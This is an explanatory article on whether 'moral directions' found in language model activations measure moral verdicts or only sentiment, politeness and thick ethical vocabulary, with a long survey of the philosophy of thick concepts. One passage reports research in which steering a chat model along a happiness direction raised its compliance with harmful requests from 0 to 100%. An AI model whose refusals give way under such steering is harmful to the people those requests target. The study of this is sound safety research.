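# Separating moral verdicts from sentiment and thick ethical concepts in model activations

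## What is a moral direction, and what else could it be measuring?

A moral direction is a line through a language model's internal states along which morally good texts score high and morally bad texts score low. Researchers can use it to measure how a model represents an act without prompting it for a moral judgment, and can shift the model's internal states along the line to see whether its answers change. They usually find the direction by recording the model's internal activity on some morally good texts and some morally bad ones, then subtracting one average from the other.

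The subtraction always produces a direction, and that direction will usually separate the good texts from the bad ones. But the two groups differ in much besides the verdict, the judgment that an act is right or wrong, all things considered. Texts about wrongdoing are mostly unpleasant and full of words like "cruel" and "betrayed". A direction that tracked only these features would look like a moral direction on ordinary examples.

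### The basic tools

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token, typically a few thousand numbers long, called the *hidden state* or activation. The model computes the next token from the last token's hidden state after the last layer. Studies that need one vector for a whole sentence mostly use the last token's hidden state, because it is the only one computed from the whole sentence. Some average the hidden states of all the tokens instead.

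A *direction* is a vector in the same space. The score of a text along it is the text's *projection*: multiply the hidden state and the direction coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products. For a hidden state $h$ and a direction $\hat d$ of length one,

$$s = \hat d \cdot h$$

The *difference of means* is the subtraction described above. If $G$ is the set of good texts and $B$ the set of bad ones, then

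$$d = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t \in G} h(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} h(t), \qquad \hat d = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) both compute a direction for each layer this way. Averaging is useful because whatever the two sets share cancels out. Cho and colleagues describe the method as holding everything else constant, but this is true only as far as the texts match. One of their pairs contrasts smuggling clean water into a war-torn city with detonating a nuclear device to trigger a tsunami. These events differ in subject and scale as well as in moral verdict. Some such differences average out over 48 pairs, but any that lean the same way in most pairs remain in the direction, and unpleasantness is an obvious candidate.

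A *linear probe* reaches a direction by another route. It is a simple classifier that predicts a label $y$ from the hidden state. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, use the standard form:

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions fit the labels, and $w$ can then be used as a direction. The two methods have different flaws. A difference of means includes every property on which the two sets differ on average, in proportion to the size of the difference. A probe gives the most weight to whatever separates the labels most reliably, which can be a small quirk of wording.

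A good score shows that the information is there. Whether the model uses it is a separate matter, and to find out, researchers intervene while the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat d$$

*Ablation* takes out whatever part of the hidden state lies along the direction, so that every text scores zero on it:

$$h' = h - (\hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d$$

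A direction can predict a label well but have little influence on the model's output. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, compared several ways of finding a direction for "utility", roughly how well a scenario turns out for the person in it. The direction from a logistic-regression probe predicted best, yet strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference between the two class averages performed best across prediction, steering and removal combined.

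The last tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild hidden states as weighted sums of a few vectors out of a large learned stock:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each vector $d_i$ is a *feature*, and $f_i(h)$ is its strength on a given text, which is zero for most features. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature stands for, for instance by looking at the texts where it is strongest. Yu and colleagues first pick the features whose vectors are closest to a moral direction they already have. This is sensible, but if that direction also measures something else, such as sentiment, the features they pick can too.

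### From word lists to chat models

The idea of a moral direction came out of research on gender bias. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a single direction in word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) that accounted for most of the difference between paired male and female words. In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues looked for a moral counterpart in sentence vectors from BERT, an early transformer language model. They put verbs such as "smile", "help", "steal" and "murder" into question templates like "Should I …?", averaged the vectors for each verb, and used principal component analysis to find the line along which these averages varied most. They took this line to be the moral direction.

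Two choices in that set-up brought in pleasantness and politeness as well as right and wrong. Many of the verbs came from lists the group had compiled earlier by ranking verbs on their closeness to pleasant words ("rainbow", "vacation", "cuddle") and unpleasant ones ("cancer", "poverty", "vomit"). The team then confirmed the lists against AFINN, a lexicon of sentiment ratings. And one of the ten templates read "Is it polite to …?". The scores are much as one would expect from these choices. "Have fun" scored as more moral than "help old people", and "greet my guests" scored far above "be moral". "Travel to Germany" scored below "lie to a friend". "Kill people" correctly scored lowest, but it is also about the most unpleasant phrase on the list.

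In a later, fuller study, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) built the direction from 54 verbs and compared its scores with people's answers to questions such as "Should I steal money?". The scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 participants in Darmstadt and at 0.79 with those of 234 online workers. These correlations are high, but in many of the questions the right answer is also the pleasant one (greet your guests, don't harm people), so a scale that measured only pleasantness would probably have produced a good part of the correlation. Some individual scores were also far from people's answers. "Eating meat" got −0.6, the same as "stealing", while the online workers rated eating meat 0.8 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the team used randomly chosen verbs instead, the correlation fell to moderate or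 disappeared, which shows that the direction depends a good deal on the verbs used to build it.

Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. At each step, the filter removed candidate words that would lower the text's score below a threshold. The probability of at least one toxic result among several unprompted attempts fell from 0.43 to 0.07, and to zero with a stricter threshold. The stricter threshold also made the text more cheerful. For example, GPT-2 tended to complete a prompt ending in "someone being an" with an insult, but with the filter it continued with "angel in my life". A filter that simply favored pleasant language might therefore have reduced toxicity too.

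Zou and colleagues moved this work to chat models. They used everyday right and wrong acts from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios, to extract a direction from the hidden states of models such as Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat. Their default method puts each scenario in a template that asks about the concept under study, pairs the scenarios, subtracts the hidden states within each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences. In their utility experiments, accuracy fell sharply without the template, so the direction depends partly on the words placed around the scenario. Recent work mostly uses the plain difference of means and tests more models. Yu and colleagues, for example, cover 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

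### Six readings of one direction

A direction built from good and bad texts may measure at least six properties. Each pair of made-up sentences in the table differs mainly in one of them. A direction should put the two sentences far apart if it measures that property, and close together if it measures only the others.

| What the direction may carry | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
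| Verdict | She sold her own bicycle to pay the rent. | She sold her neighbour's bicycle to pay the rent. |
| Valence or sentiment | The storm missed the village. | The storm flattened the village. |
| Thick vocabulary | He was thrifty with the club's money. | He was stingy with the club's money. |
| Politeness | Could you please send me the file? | Send me the file. |
| Moral relevance | They argued about whether lying is ever right. | They argued about whether the bridge is steel. |
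| Cue word | Keeping the extra change is morally | Keeping the extra change is |

*Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant a word or event is, and *sentiment* is the positive or negative attitude a text expresses. Nobody in the storm sentences does anything right or wrong, yet one sentence is much more pleasant than the other. The BERT studies show how easily the choice of verbs can introduce such a difference.

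A *thick term* such as "cruel", "honest" or "stingy" both describes and evaluates, whereas a *thin term* such as "good" or "wrong" evaluates with little or no description. Cho and colleagues built one of their moral directions, for models that turn a whole text into a single vector, from short phrases that mix the two kinds. The good phrases include "ethical" and "very conscientious", and the bad ones include "unethical", "truly nefarious" and "without honor". A direction built from such lists will contain some conscientiousness and some honour along with the verdict, and nobody can tell from the direction alone how much of each. Thin terms are also a problem because they aren't specific to morality. Cho and colleagues first suspected a confusion because people use the word "good" for deeds, meals and sentences alike.

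Politeness can vary in the tone of a text, as in the table, or in the behavior of the people it describes, as when someone interrupts a speaker.

A text is morally relevant if it is about a moral matter, whatever the verdict. A direction can pick up moral relevance when researchers contrast moral texts with neutral ones but don't contrast good with bad. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), for example, trains a separate probe for each of six "moral foundations" (areas of moral concern such as care, fairness and loyalty) at each of 16 layers, to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones. That gives 96 directions per model, all pointing from neutral towards moral content. The labels don't separate right from wrong, so a theft and the return of stolen goods could score alike. Yu and colleagues guard against part of this by also comparing moral violations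 with breaches of mere convention in the same format, so that both sides describe something wrong and differ in the kind of wrong.

The cue word is the easiest of the six to overlook, because it is part of the question rather than the act being judged. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A part of the model that reacts to such prompts may be reacting to the moral subject, to the call for a judgment of someone's conduct, or to the word "morally". The second possibility widens the list, because people also judge conduct as unwise (skipping a safety check) or rude, and a direction might represent any such judgment.

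### A toy example with two axes

More than one of these readings can be true of the same direction, and the subtraction will normally produce such a blend. This can be shown with a two-axis example in which all the coordinates are invented. The first coordinate of a text represents its verdict, and the second represents its valence.

Suppose the good words average (1, 0.8) and the bad words average (−1, −0.7). Good words are mostly pleasant and bad words mostly unpleasant, so the two coordinates rise and fall together. The difference of means is

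$$(1, 0.8) - (-1, -0.7) = (2, 1.5)$$

The vector (2, 1.5) has length $\sqrt{4 + 2.25} = 2.5$, so its unit direction is (0.8, 0.6). A text's score is 0.8 times its verdict plus 0.6 times its valence.

| Text | (Verdict, valence) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average good word | (1, 0.8) | 1.28 |
| Sunny afternoon, no verdict at all | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| Justified but painful act | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| Pleasant wrong | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
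| Average bad word | (−1, −0.7) | −1.22 |

The direction works very well on words like those used to build it, where the two averages lie 2.5 apart. The justified act and the pleasant wrong are still in the right order, but only 0.4 apart. If the pain and the pleasure are 50% stronger, at (1, −1.5) and (−1, 1.5), the scores become −0.1 and 0.1, so the wrong act scores higher than the justified one. Even at the original strengths, the sunny afternoon scores higher than the justified act, although nobody in it has done anything.

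Interventions on this direction also mix verdict with valence. Steering by one unit adds 0.8 of verdict and 0.6 of valence, whatever the researcher meant to add. Ablation is more misleading because its effect varies with the input. It leaves the average good word with (verdict, valence) coordinates of (−0.02, 0.03), which are so close to zero that the result looks like proof that the direction held the verdict. However, it leaves the justified but painful act at (0.84, −1.12), with most of the verdict still in place, and the sunny afternoon at (−0.48, 0.64), which gives a negative verdict to a text that had none.

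A real hidden state has thousands of coordinates and represents more than two properties, whose axes need not be at right angles, but the arithmetic is the same. If the good and bad texts had the same average valence, the second coordinate of the difference would be zero.

### Why it matters for monitoring and steering

Monitoring a model with a direction like the toy one will produce false alarms about amputations and prison sentences, and will miss the charming fraud. Zou and colleagues found a similar false alarm when they ran an immorality indicator on a chat model, Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, while it wrote. The indicator activated when the model considered threatening or harming children with a firearm, but also when the words "use the gun" appeared in harmless output. They attributed the false alarm to the phrase's strong association with immoral behaviour.

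Probes have a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on five kinds of ethical scenario in six models, then reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning. The probes' predictions for the old and new wordings correlated only weakly. Steering along the probe directions changed the model's preference between the answers labelled A and B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. The probes' original accuracy therefore partly reflected the benchmark's phrasing rather than a grasp of ethics.

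If a moral direction also encodes other things, such as pleasantness, steering with it may have harmful effects. When Zou and colleagues steered LLaMA-2-Chat-13B along a happiness direction, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 100%. Steering along a sadness direction left compliance at 0. This doesn't prove that a moral direction with a large pleasantness component would have the same effect as the happiness direction, but it is a reason to check before using one to make a model behave better.

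La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, checked whether a moral direction affects choices more than a merely favourable one does. In their tests, a chat model plays a character who must decide, for example, how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. They built the moral direction from the difference between accounts of the character's past good deeds and accounts of neutral ones. Across eight models, adding it generally made the moral choice more likely, by up to 17 percentage points, and subtracting it made that choice less likely. They then built a second direction from favourable, non-moral texts and applied it at the same place and strength. The moral direction had the larger effect on the probability of the moral choice in 14 of 16 comparisons (eight models, with each direction added and subtracted).

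So favourable tone alone does not explain that direction's effect, but moral relevance still might. The good deeds, unlike the neutral ones, concern a moral matter, and a model pushed to treat the €30 as a moral matter might return it for that reason alone.

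## Can the verdict in a thick concept be separated from its description?

Researchers who build a moral direction by averaging over words like "cruel" and "honest" hope to cancel what is peculiar to each word and keep the evaluation they share. This works only if the evaluation can be separated from the rest of each word's meaning, which philosophers have debated since the 1950s. According to Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, most think it can be, at least in principle, though they disagree about how. The rest hold that the meaning of a word like "cruel" has no separate evaluative and descriptive parts.

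The border between thin terms like "bad" and thick ones like "selfish", which also describe the act, isn't sharp. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Pekka Väyrynen's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives "just" and "fair" as examples of words that describe more than "good" does and less than "cruel". R. M. Hare thought that even "good" carries some description, and that thin and thick terms differ in whether the evaluation or the description is more firmly attached to the word. The description is more firmly attached in "selfish", since we would still understand free-marketeers who began to use the word as praise, but not if they began to use it for acts of generosity.

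The term "thick concept" comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), whose examples include coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. Williams thought such concepts are both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". They are world-guided because people who have learned one can see whether it fits a new case, and can get it wrong. They are action-guiding because when one applies, someone often has a reason to do or avoid something. The dispute is about how one concept can be both.

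### Foot on rudeness

Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, used the word "rude" to attack the view that no statement of fact can ever entail an evaluation. Calling behaviour rude expresses mild disapproval, but people can only apply the word to behaviour that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, such as keeping your hat on in someone else's house or pushing a person out of the way. Foot asked whether someone could admit that behaviour met this description and still deny that it was rude. Such a person would have to call something else rude, and if they chose walking slowly up to a front door, they would have lost hold of the concept. Foot concluded that the factual statement entails the evaluative one.

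The usual reply, modeled on one that Hare made using slurs, applies the same argument to "lewd". If an overt sexual display is by definition lewd, and whatever is lewd is bad in a way, then anyone who admits that a dance is an overt sexual display must think it bad in a way. But plenty of people would admit that the dance is an overt sexual display and deny that it is bad in any way, without contradicting themselves. If accepting the facts doesn't commit someone to the disapproval in "lewd", it is hard to see why it should for "rude".

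But refusing to call the dance lewd doesn't show that it isn't lewd. Foot allowed that a person may reject the whole practice of praising and blaming people for their manners, in which case no one can argue with that person about what is rude.

### Two components and an outsider

Hare's own account splits the thick term in two. A description fixes which things the word applies to, and an evaluation comes attached, like a flag. For a thick term T, the analysis has this form:

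> "x is T" means "x has features A, B and C, and is good (or bad) for having them."

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, think this split is about right for an ethnic slur, which picks out a nationality and adds contempt for it. The split also makes criticism easy to understand. Simon Blackburn gives the example of men who call adult women "cute" and so admire them for seeming childlike and unthreatening. He argued that people must be able to separate the appearance from the admiration in order to object.

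John McDowell argued against this kind of analysis in 1981. If a description alone determined where a word applies, an outsider could learn the description and predict which new acts a community would call courageous, without trying to understand what the community admires about them. McDowell found this implausible and concluded that the description and the evaluation can't always be separated. Williams agreed, arguing that how people extend a concept to new cases depends on the interest that gives the concept its point.

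The argument doesn't require the outsider to share the community's values, though critics often think it does. The outsider only has to grasp the evaluative point in imagination. McDowell said explicitly that someone need have no difficulty predicting the word's use without sharing the admiration, and Williams described an observer who understands a concept but would never use it. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, finds this misreading in Hare, who answered that a hard-bitten person who cares nothing for kindness could still predict whom others will call kind. Hare may be right, but this leaves open whether the person makes the prediction by description alone. Blomberg also thinks McDowell's side needs to explain what grasping a value in imagination involves, if it is neither sharing the value nor knowing a neutral description.

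In reply, Blackburn granted that some concepts have no descriptive unity but denied that this matters. Funny things, for example, may have nothing in common except that people find them funny. He thought consistency requires only that we worry when we react differently to two cases and can't point to a difference between them.

Elstein and Hurka have the more useful reply, because they accept McDowell's premise and still separate the verdict from the description. Their first pattern specifies only part of the description. To call a distribution just is to say that it is good, and that some unspecified features of how it shares things out make it good. An egalitarian and someone who believes in rewarding merit can then mean the same thing by "just" and disagree about what is just. The description rules out some uses (helping a stranger isn't distributively just, however generous), but nobody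 can tell which distributions the word covers without deciding what makes a distribution good.

Elstein and Hurka's second pattern puts another evaluation inside the description. Courage, for example, involves accepting harm for the sake of goods greater than the harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous, while someone who risks death to keep a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy, and telling the two apart requires knowing what their goals are worth. The pattern also handles an example that Hilary Putnam raised against separation. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel, whereas a person who corrupts a gifted youth to stop the talent from developing may be very cruel without causing any felt pain. Elstein and Hurka define cruelty as causing some evil, either out of desire for it or with indifference to it, which fits the corrupter but not the surgeons.

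McDowell's argument therefore refutes Hare's formula but does not rule out separation in general. It does show that a neutral description is a poor substitute for a thick word, which is a problem for anyone writing matched sentences with and without thick words.

### "Lewd", "chaste" and the pragmatic view

On all of these accounts except Blackburn's, which is harder to place, the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. Väyrynen, in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, calls this the standard view and contrasts it with a weaker, broadly pragmatic connection, in which speakers convey the evaluation by using the word, but it isn't part of what the word means. The best evidence for the pragmatic view comes from objectionable thick terms, which are words that convey evaluations some speakers reject.

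People who see nothing praiseworthy in sexual restraint understand "chaste" and know whom others would call chaste, but they avoid saying "Isolde is chaste". They also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste", "Is Isolde chaste?" and "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan", even though a speaker can use these without claiming that Isolde is chaste. If praise were part of what makes "Isolde is chaste" true, these people should be happy to say that no one is chaste. Their reluctance suggests that the praise is a background assumption of the conversation, which remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question.

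Speakers can sometimes drop the attitude as well. The philosopher Matti Eklund imagines someone complaining that this year's carnival was fun but wasn't lewd, and hoping for better next year. The complaint makes sense without expressing any disapproval of lewdness. Väyrynen's explanation is that the evaluation is normally "not at issue". It is common knowledge that most people who say "lewd" disapprove of what they apply it to, so hearers assume the disapproval unless something cancels it.

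Brent Kyle defends the standard view by arguing that people who think restraint is never praiseworthy must think that nothing is chaste. He says they avoid asking "Is Isolde chaste?" because the question treats her being chaste as possible, and avoid saying "Isolde isn't chaste" because it suggests that she is unchaste. His explanation uses two mechanisms, while Väyrynen's uses one. On the other hand, it sounds very odd to call something cruel and add that it isn't bad in any way. When Willemsen and Reuter tested such denials, people found them nearly as contradictory as denying a strict entailment. This counts against treating the evaluation as an ordinary conversational hint, but less against Väyrynen, who takes the association between the word and the evaluation to be standing and routine.

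### One respect, overall verdict, reason to act

Suppose a woman is hiding from her violent husband in a neighbour's house. The husband asks the neighbour whether she is there, and the neighbour says yes. The answer was honest, and it was wrong to give it.

Calling the answer "honest" evaluates it in one respect, while calling it "wrong" gives a verdict that takes everything into account, including the danger to the woman. The honesty of a true answer was a reason to give it, but the danger outweighed that reason. Williams allowed for this when he said that the reasons thick concepts supply need not be decisive. Foot noted the reverse case, in which a little rudeness is sometimes appropriate even though "rude" remains a word of condemnation.

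The formulas above can hide the difference between calling something selfish and calling it wrong. Elstein and Hurka analyse one sense of "selfish" as "wrong" plus a partly unspecified description, so in that sense no selfish act is right. But they also recognise a sense that applies to motives. A person who prefers 10 units of their own happiness to 11 of someone else's may have a somewhat selfish motive and still do nothing wrong. Williams went further and denied that thick judgments must imply any all-purpose "ought". In his view, people make such an "ought" judgment when they step back from their practices and ask whether this is the right way to go on.

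So even if the separabilists are right, the component they separate may not be a verdict. A direction averaged from thick words could measure "good or bad in some respect" perfectly and still give the neighbour's honest answer a high score.

Reasons differ from both kinds of evaluation because a plain fact can supply a reason. For example, the fact that a T-shirt is red is a reason not to wear it to a funeral. Willemsen and Martens, in *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act*, tested whether evaluative words are more closely tied to reasons than descriptive words are. They told 400 people about Sally, who is weighing her options and completes the sentence "Doing this would be …" with a single word about one of them. Participants rated how far the remark would count against the option (−4) or in its favour (4). In a second study, with about 400 more people, another character, Amy,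 made the remark to Sally.

In a third study, 601 people rated whether a speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). The speaker described what Robin did last week with a word such as "cruel" and added that this isn't to say Robin should have acted differently. When the word was positive, she added instead that this isn't to say Robin should have acted that way.

| Kind of word | Sally's own note | Amy's remark | Contradiction |
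|---|---|---|---|
| Thin positive ("right", "praiseworthy") | 2.81 | 2.41 | 4.50 |
| Thick positive ("honest", "generous") | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.36 |
| Descriptive ("ordinary", "pragmatic") | 1.11 | 0.58 | 2.78 |
| Thick negative ("cruel", "rude") | −2.43 | −2.10 | 3.63 |
| Thin negative ("wrong", "bad") | −2.29 | −2.16 | 4.69 |

In the first two studies, thick and thin words counted about equally for or against an option, and descriptive words leaned slightly towards approval. In the third study, taking back the "should" sounded more contradictory after a thin word than after a thick one. After "honest" or "generous", it sounded no more contradictory than after a descriptive word. All of these ratings were far below the 8.01 that people gave to real contradictions, such as calling something a couch and declining to call it furniture.

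Willemsen and Martens conclude that the reason to act is probably a conversational implication rather than part of the word's meaning. But in their test sentence the speaker withdraws a "should", which is closer to a verdict than to a reason. Someone who thinks that Robin's cruelty counted against the act, but that something else outweighed it, can say the sentence without contradiction. Willemsen and Martens raise this possibility themselves, using the example of a needlessly hurtful truth, and suggest that people may hear "wrong" as an all-things-considered judgment. On this reading, the study is better evidence that thick words don't express a verdict than that they don't give reasons.

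### What each position would predict in hidden states

None of these philosophers was writing about language models. The expectations that follow are derivations from their positions, not experimental findings.

Let $h(T)$ be a model's average hidden state on sentences that apply a thick word $T$ to some acts, and $h(D_T)$ its average on sentences that describe the same acts neutrally. The difference

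$$\delta_T = h(T) - h(D_T)$$

is what the thick word adds. If Hare is right, and if the model's representations follow the structure of the meaning, then

$$\delta_T \approx a_T\, e$$

with one evaluative direction $e$ for all thick words, and a number $a_T$ that is positive for "honest" and negative for "cruel". Ablating $e$ should remove the evaluation and leave the model just as good at sorting cruel acts from other acts, because the description alone does the sorting.

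If Elstein and Hurka are right, we should also expect a shared $e$, but ablating it should make the model worse at applying the word. A model that couldn't represent which distributions are good would have trouble telling which are just. For "courageous", the relevant evaluation is of the person's goal, so it should appear at the words that describe what the person was fighting for.

On McDowell's and Williams's view, no component shared by thick words determines what each word applies to. The activation differences for "cruel", "rude" and "selfish" might still overlap, since all three words express disapproval. But if their view is right, that overlap and a neutral description together shouldn't be enough to predict which new acts the model will call cruel.

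Väyrynen's view makes a similar prediction to Hare's about ablation, because the evaluation doesn't help determine what the word applies to. The views differ on how context affects the evaluative component. On Väyrynen's view, it should persist in "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", and shrink when speakers make clear that they intend no praise, as with the disappointed carnival-goer.

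### Why geometry alone would not settle it

Finding a direction that separates thick words from neutral descriptions shows very little, because a difference of means can do this even when the words share nothing. Suppose that 25 disapproving words add 25 vectors of length one, all at right angles to one another. A space with thousands of dimensions has ample room for them. The average of the 25 vectors has length 1/5, and each word scores

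$$\delta_T \cdot \hat m = \frac{1}{\sqrt{25}} = 0.2$$

higher along its direction $\hat m$ than the matching neutral description does. The direction separates all 25 words from their descriptions, although no two of the words have any evaluative component in common. A 26th word, at right angles to the rest, would gain nothing. Researchers therefore need to test the direction on thick words that played no part in building it.

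Success on new words would show that the model has a shared component, but not whether the disapproval in a word like "cruel" belongs to its meaning or comes from how people use it. Models would pick up the association in either case, because "cruel" nearly always goes with disapproval in the text they learn from.

Finding a neutral pattern in the hidden states that picks out exactly the cruel acts wouldn't settle the question either. Water is H₂O, but "H₂O" isn't part of the meaning of "water", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a thick term could similarly have a descriptive equivalent that its meaning doesn't contain. Such a pattern would count against the stronger claim that cruel acts have nothing non-evaluative in common. Even then, a language model is a poor stand-in for McDowell's outsider, because its training text is full of the community's praise and blame.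 A model that applies "cruel" correctly also may not have found a neutral pattern. Blomberg cites Jonathan Dancy's argument that neural networks could master a concept whose instances have no descriptive feature in common.

This difficulty already arises in experiments on people. In a commentary on Willemsen's *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Bianca Cepollaro observes that each side can treat the result that suits it as reliable and explain the rest by some secondary mechanism. Both sides can do the same with results from hidden states. A separabilist who finds no shared direction can say the model encodes the evaluation in some form that a single direction can't capture. An inseparabilist who finds one can say the model abstracted it from the thick concepts, much as some philosophers think people arrived at "bad" by way of "cruel" and "rude".

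## How can evaluative words be told from merely pleasant or unpleasant ones?

Philosophers on both sides of that dispute agree that "cruel" and "honest" evaluate, whereas "sunny" only describes something most people like. Anyone who builds a moral direction from word lists needs a way to tell the two kinds apart. The obvious tool is a sentiment dictionary, which scores words by how positive or negative they are. Schramowski and colleagues used one to confirm the verb lists behind their BERT direction.

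Sentiment scores can't separate evaluative words from merely pleasant or unpleasant ones, because a word of each kind can have the same score. *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* (Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, 2023) gives four such pairs from SentiWords, a dictionary that scores words from −1 to +1.

| SentiWords score | Evaluates | Is only pleasant or unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
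| +0.76 | honest | sunny |
| +0.32 | diligent | young |
| −0.33 | careless | empty |
| −0.71 | rude | moldy |

Reuter and colleagues call the words in the right-hand column *value-associated*. People like or dislike what these words describe, but don't normally use them to approve or disapprove of anything. Being homeless is bad for a person, for example, but calling someone homeless does not criticise them. Context can override this normal use, as when someone complains of an empty promise.

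Sentiment researchers use "sentiment" to cover opinion, emotion, attitude and evaluation, so a score of +0.76 could reflect any of these. They never meant their scores to separate evaluative words from merely pleasant or unpleasant ones.

### The "truly" test

Reuter and colleagues looked for a sign of evaluation in how people combine words. Their idea came from research on nouns like "mechanic", which can name either a job or an ideal. We might call a philosopher who spends all his spare time fixing things a "true mechanic", because "true" picks out the ideal. The team expected "truly" to bring out the evaluation in an adjective in a similar way. "Truly honest" sounds natural, while "truly sunny" sounds odd.

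They chose 45 adjectives: 6 thin, 10 thick and moral, 10 thick but non-moral, 10 value-associated and 9 purely descriptive. The thick and value-associated words had similar sentiment strength, at 0.56 and 0.49 on average (ignoring plus and minus signs), so sentiment was unlikely to explain a large difference between them. For each adjective $x$, the team took all its uses in the Corpus of Contemporary American English and worked out the share $t_x$ that followed "truly". Because "truly" is fairly rare, they also worked out the share $r_x$ that followed "really". They then divided each share by its average over all 45 adjectives and took the mean of the two results:

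$$\text{eval}_x = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_x}{\bar t} + \frac{r_x}{\bar r}\right)$$

For example, "courageous" follows "truly" 2.74 times per thousand uses, 3.3 times the average, and follows "really" 4.22 times per thousand, 0.75 times the average. Its eval score is therefore about 2.0. As a control, the team also counted "very", which strengthens any word that comes in degrees, evaluative or not.

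| Group | Examples | Average eval | "Very" per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | good, awful | 2.31 | 11.1 |
| Thick, non-moral | delicious, boring | 1.75 | 15.5 |
| Thick, moral | honest, cruel | 0.99 | 28.4 |
| Value-associated | sunny, homeless | 0.25 | 9.1 |
| Descriptive | narrow, wooden | 0.22 | 14.1 |

Value-associated words have almost the same eval scores as descriptive ones, though their sentiment is nearly as strong as that of thick words. Some of them, such as "closed" and "homeless", hardly come in degrees and might rarely follow "truly" for that reason. But "quiet" follows "very" about as often as "rude" does, and its eval score is only 0.39, half that of "rude". Across all 45 words, the "very" counts had almost no correlation with eval.

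A simple statistical model then used the eval scores to sort the words into evaluative and non-evaluative. The team left out "awful" and "disgusting" as outliers, and the model sorted 39 of the remaining 43 words correctly (90.7%). Always answering "evaluative" would have been correct for 24 (55.8%). The model learned from the same 43 words, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

The model's four errors were classifying "rich" and "loud" as evaluative and "friendly" and "cruel" as not evaluative. A test that misclassifies "cruel" can't be relied on for single words. One cause is that "truly" and "really" have other uses. For example, calling someone "truly rich" means that they have billions rather than millions, and isn't praise. The scores also depend on the corpus. When the team checked six of the words on Reddit, the score for "generous" rose from 0.63 to 1.51.

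Reuter and colleagues also tested the model on words whose status is disputed. It gave "lewd" an 8% chance of being evaluative and "happy" almost 100%. They defend the result for "happy" by citing evidence that people's norms influence whom they call happy. But "happy" has a sentiment score of +0.85, so a researcher trying to keep pleasantness out of a moral direction would not want it on the list.

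### Sentiment from neighbouring words

The adjectives used alongside a word might be a better guide to whether it is evaluative than its own dictionary score. People tend to join adjectives of similar tone with "and", as in "generous and friendly" or "dry and dusty". Baumgartner (2022), in *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, collected Reddit comments that joined one of the same 45 adjectives to another adjective in this way. A classifier then used the other adjective's SentiWords score, and whether the thing described was animate (a person, animal or plant), to predict whether the adjective under study was evaluative.

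Baumgartner trained classifiers on 80% of the final data set's 18,301 sentences and tested them on the rest. The best classifier was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 56.8% for always giving the more common answer. With this many sentences, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the classifier made only about one-eighth fewer errors. It also labelled more than half of the non-evaluative cases as evaluative.

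In comparisons between individual groups, Baumgartner's classifier separated moral thick words from descriptive ones with 67.6% accuracy, against a baseline of 50.6%. With value-associated words in place of descriptive ones, accuracy fell to 59.4%, against a baseline of 51.0%. It separated value-associated words from thin ones with 63.6% accuracy, against a baseline of 61.8%, and a simpler linear version did no better than the baseline. The neighbours' sentiment is therefore a much better sign of whether a word is emotionally charged than of whether it evaluates. These results don't show that the method is worse than the "truly" test, because the classifier used one neighbour in one sentence, while an eval score summarises thousands of uses.

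An adjective was also more likely to be evaluative when it described something animate, which makes sense because people can be reckless or selfish and objects can't. The effect was clear when the neighbouring adjective was strongly positive but disappeared when it was strongly negative. In studies of language models, if the evaluative words in a test set mostly describe people and the value-associated words mostly describe weather and rooms, a direction that separates them may only reflect whether the text is about a person.

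### Taking the evaluation back

The cancellability test checks whether a speaker can use a word and then withdraw the evaluation. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed it to distinguish what a sentence means from what a speaker merely suggests by saying it. Willemsen and Reuter adapted it for thick words.

Participants read a statement in which a speaker applies a word and then tries to take back the evaluation, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". They rate from 1 to 9 how clearly the speaker contradicts herself. The researchers then compare this rating with those for sentences whose status is already clear. For example, "Zoe ate some of the cookies" suggests that Zoe left a few, but the speaker can add without contradiction that she may have eaten them all. Other comparison sentences are real contradictions, such as saying that something is a couch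 but isn't furniture.

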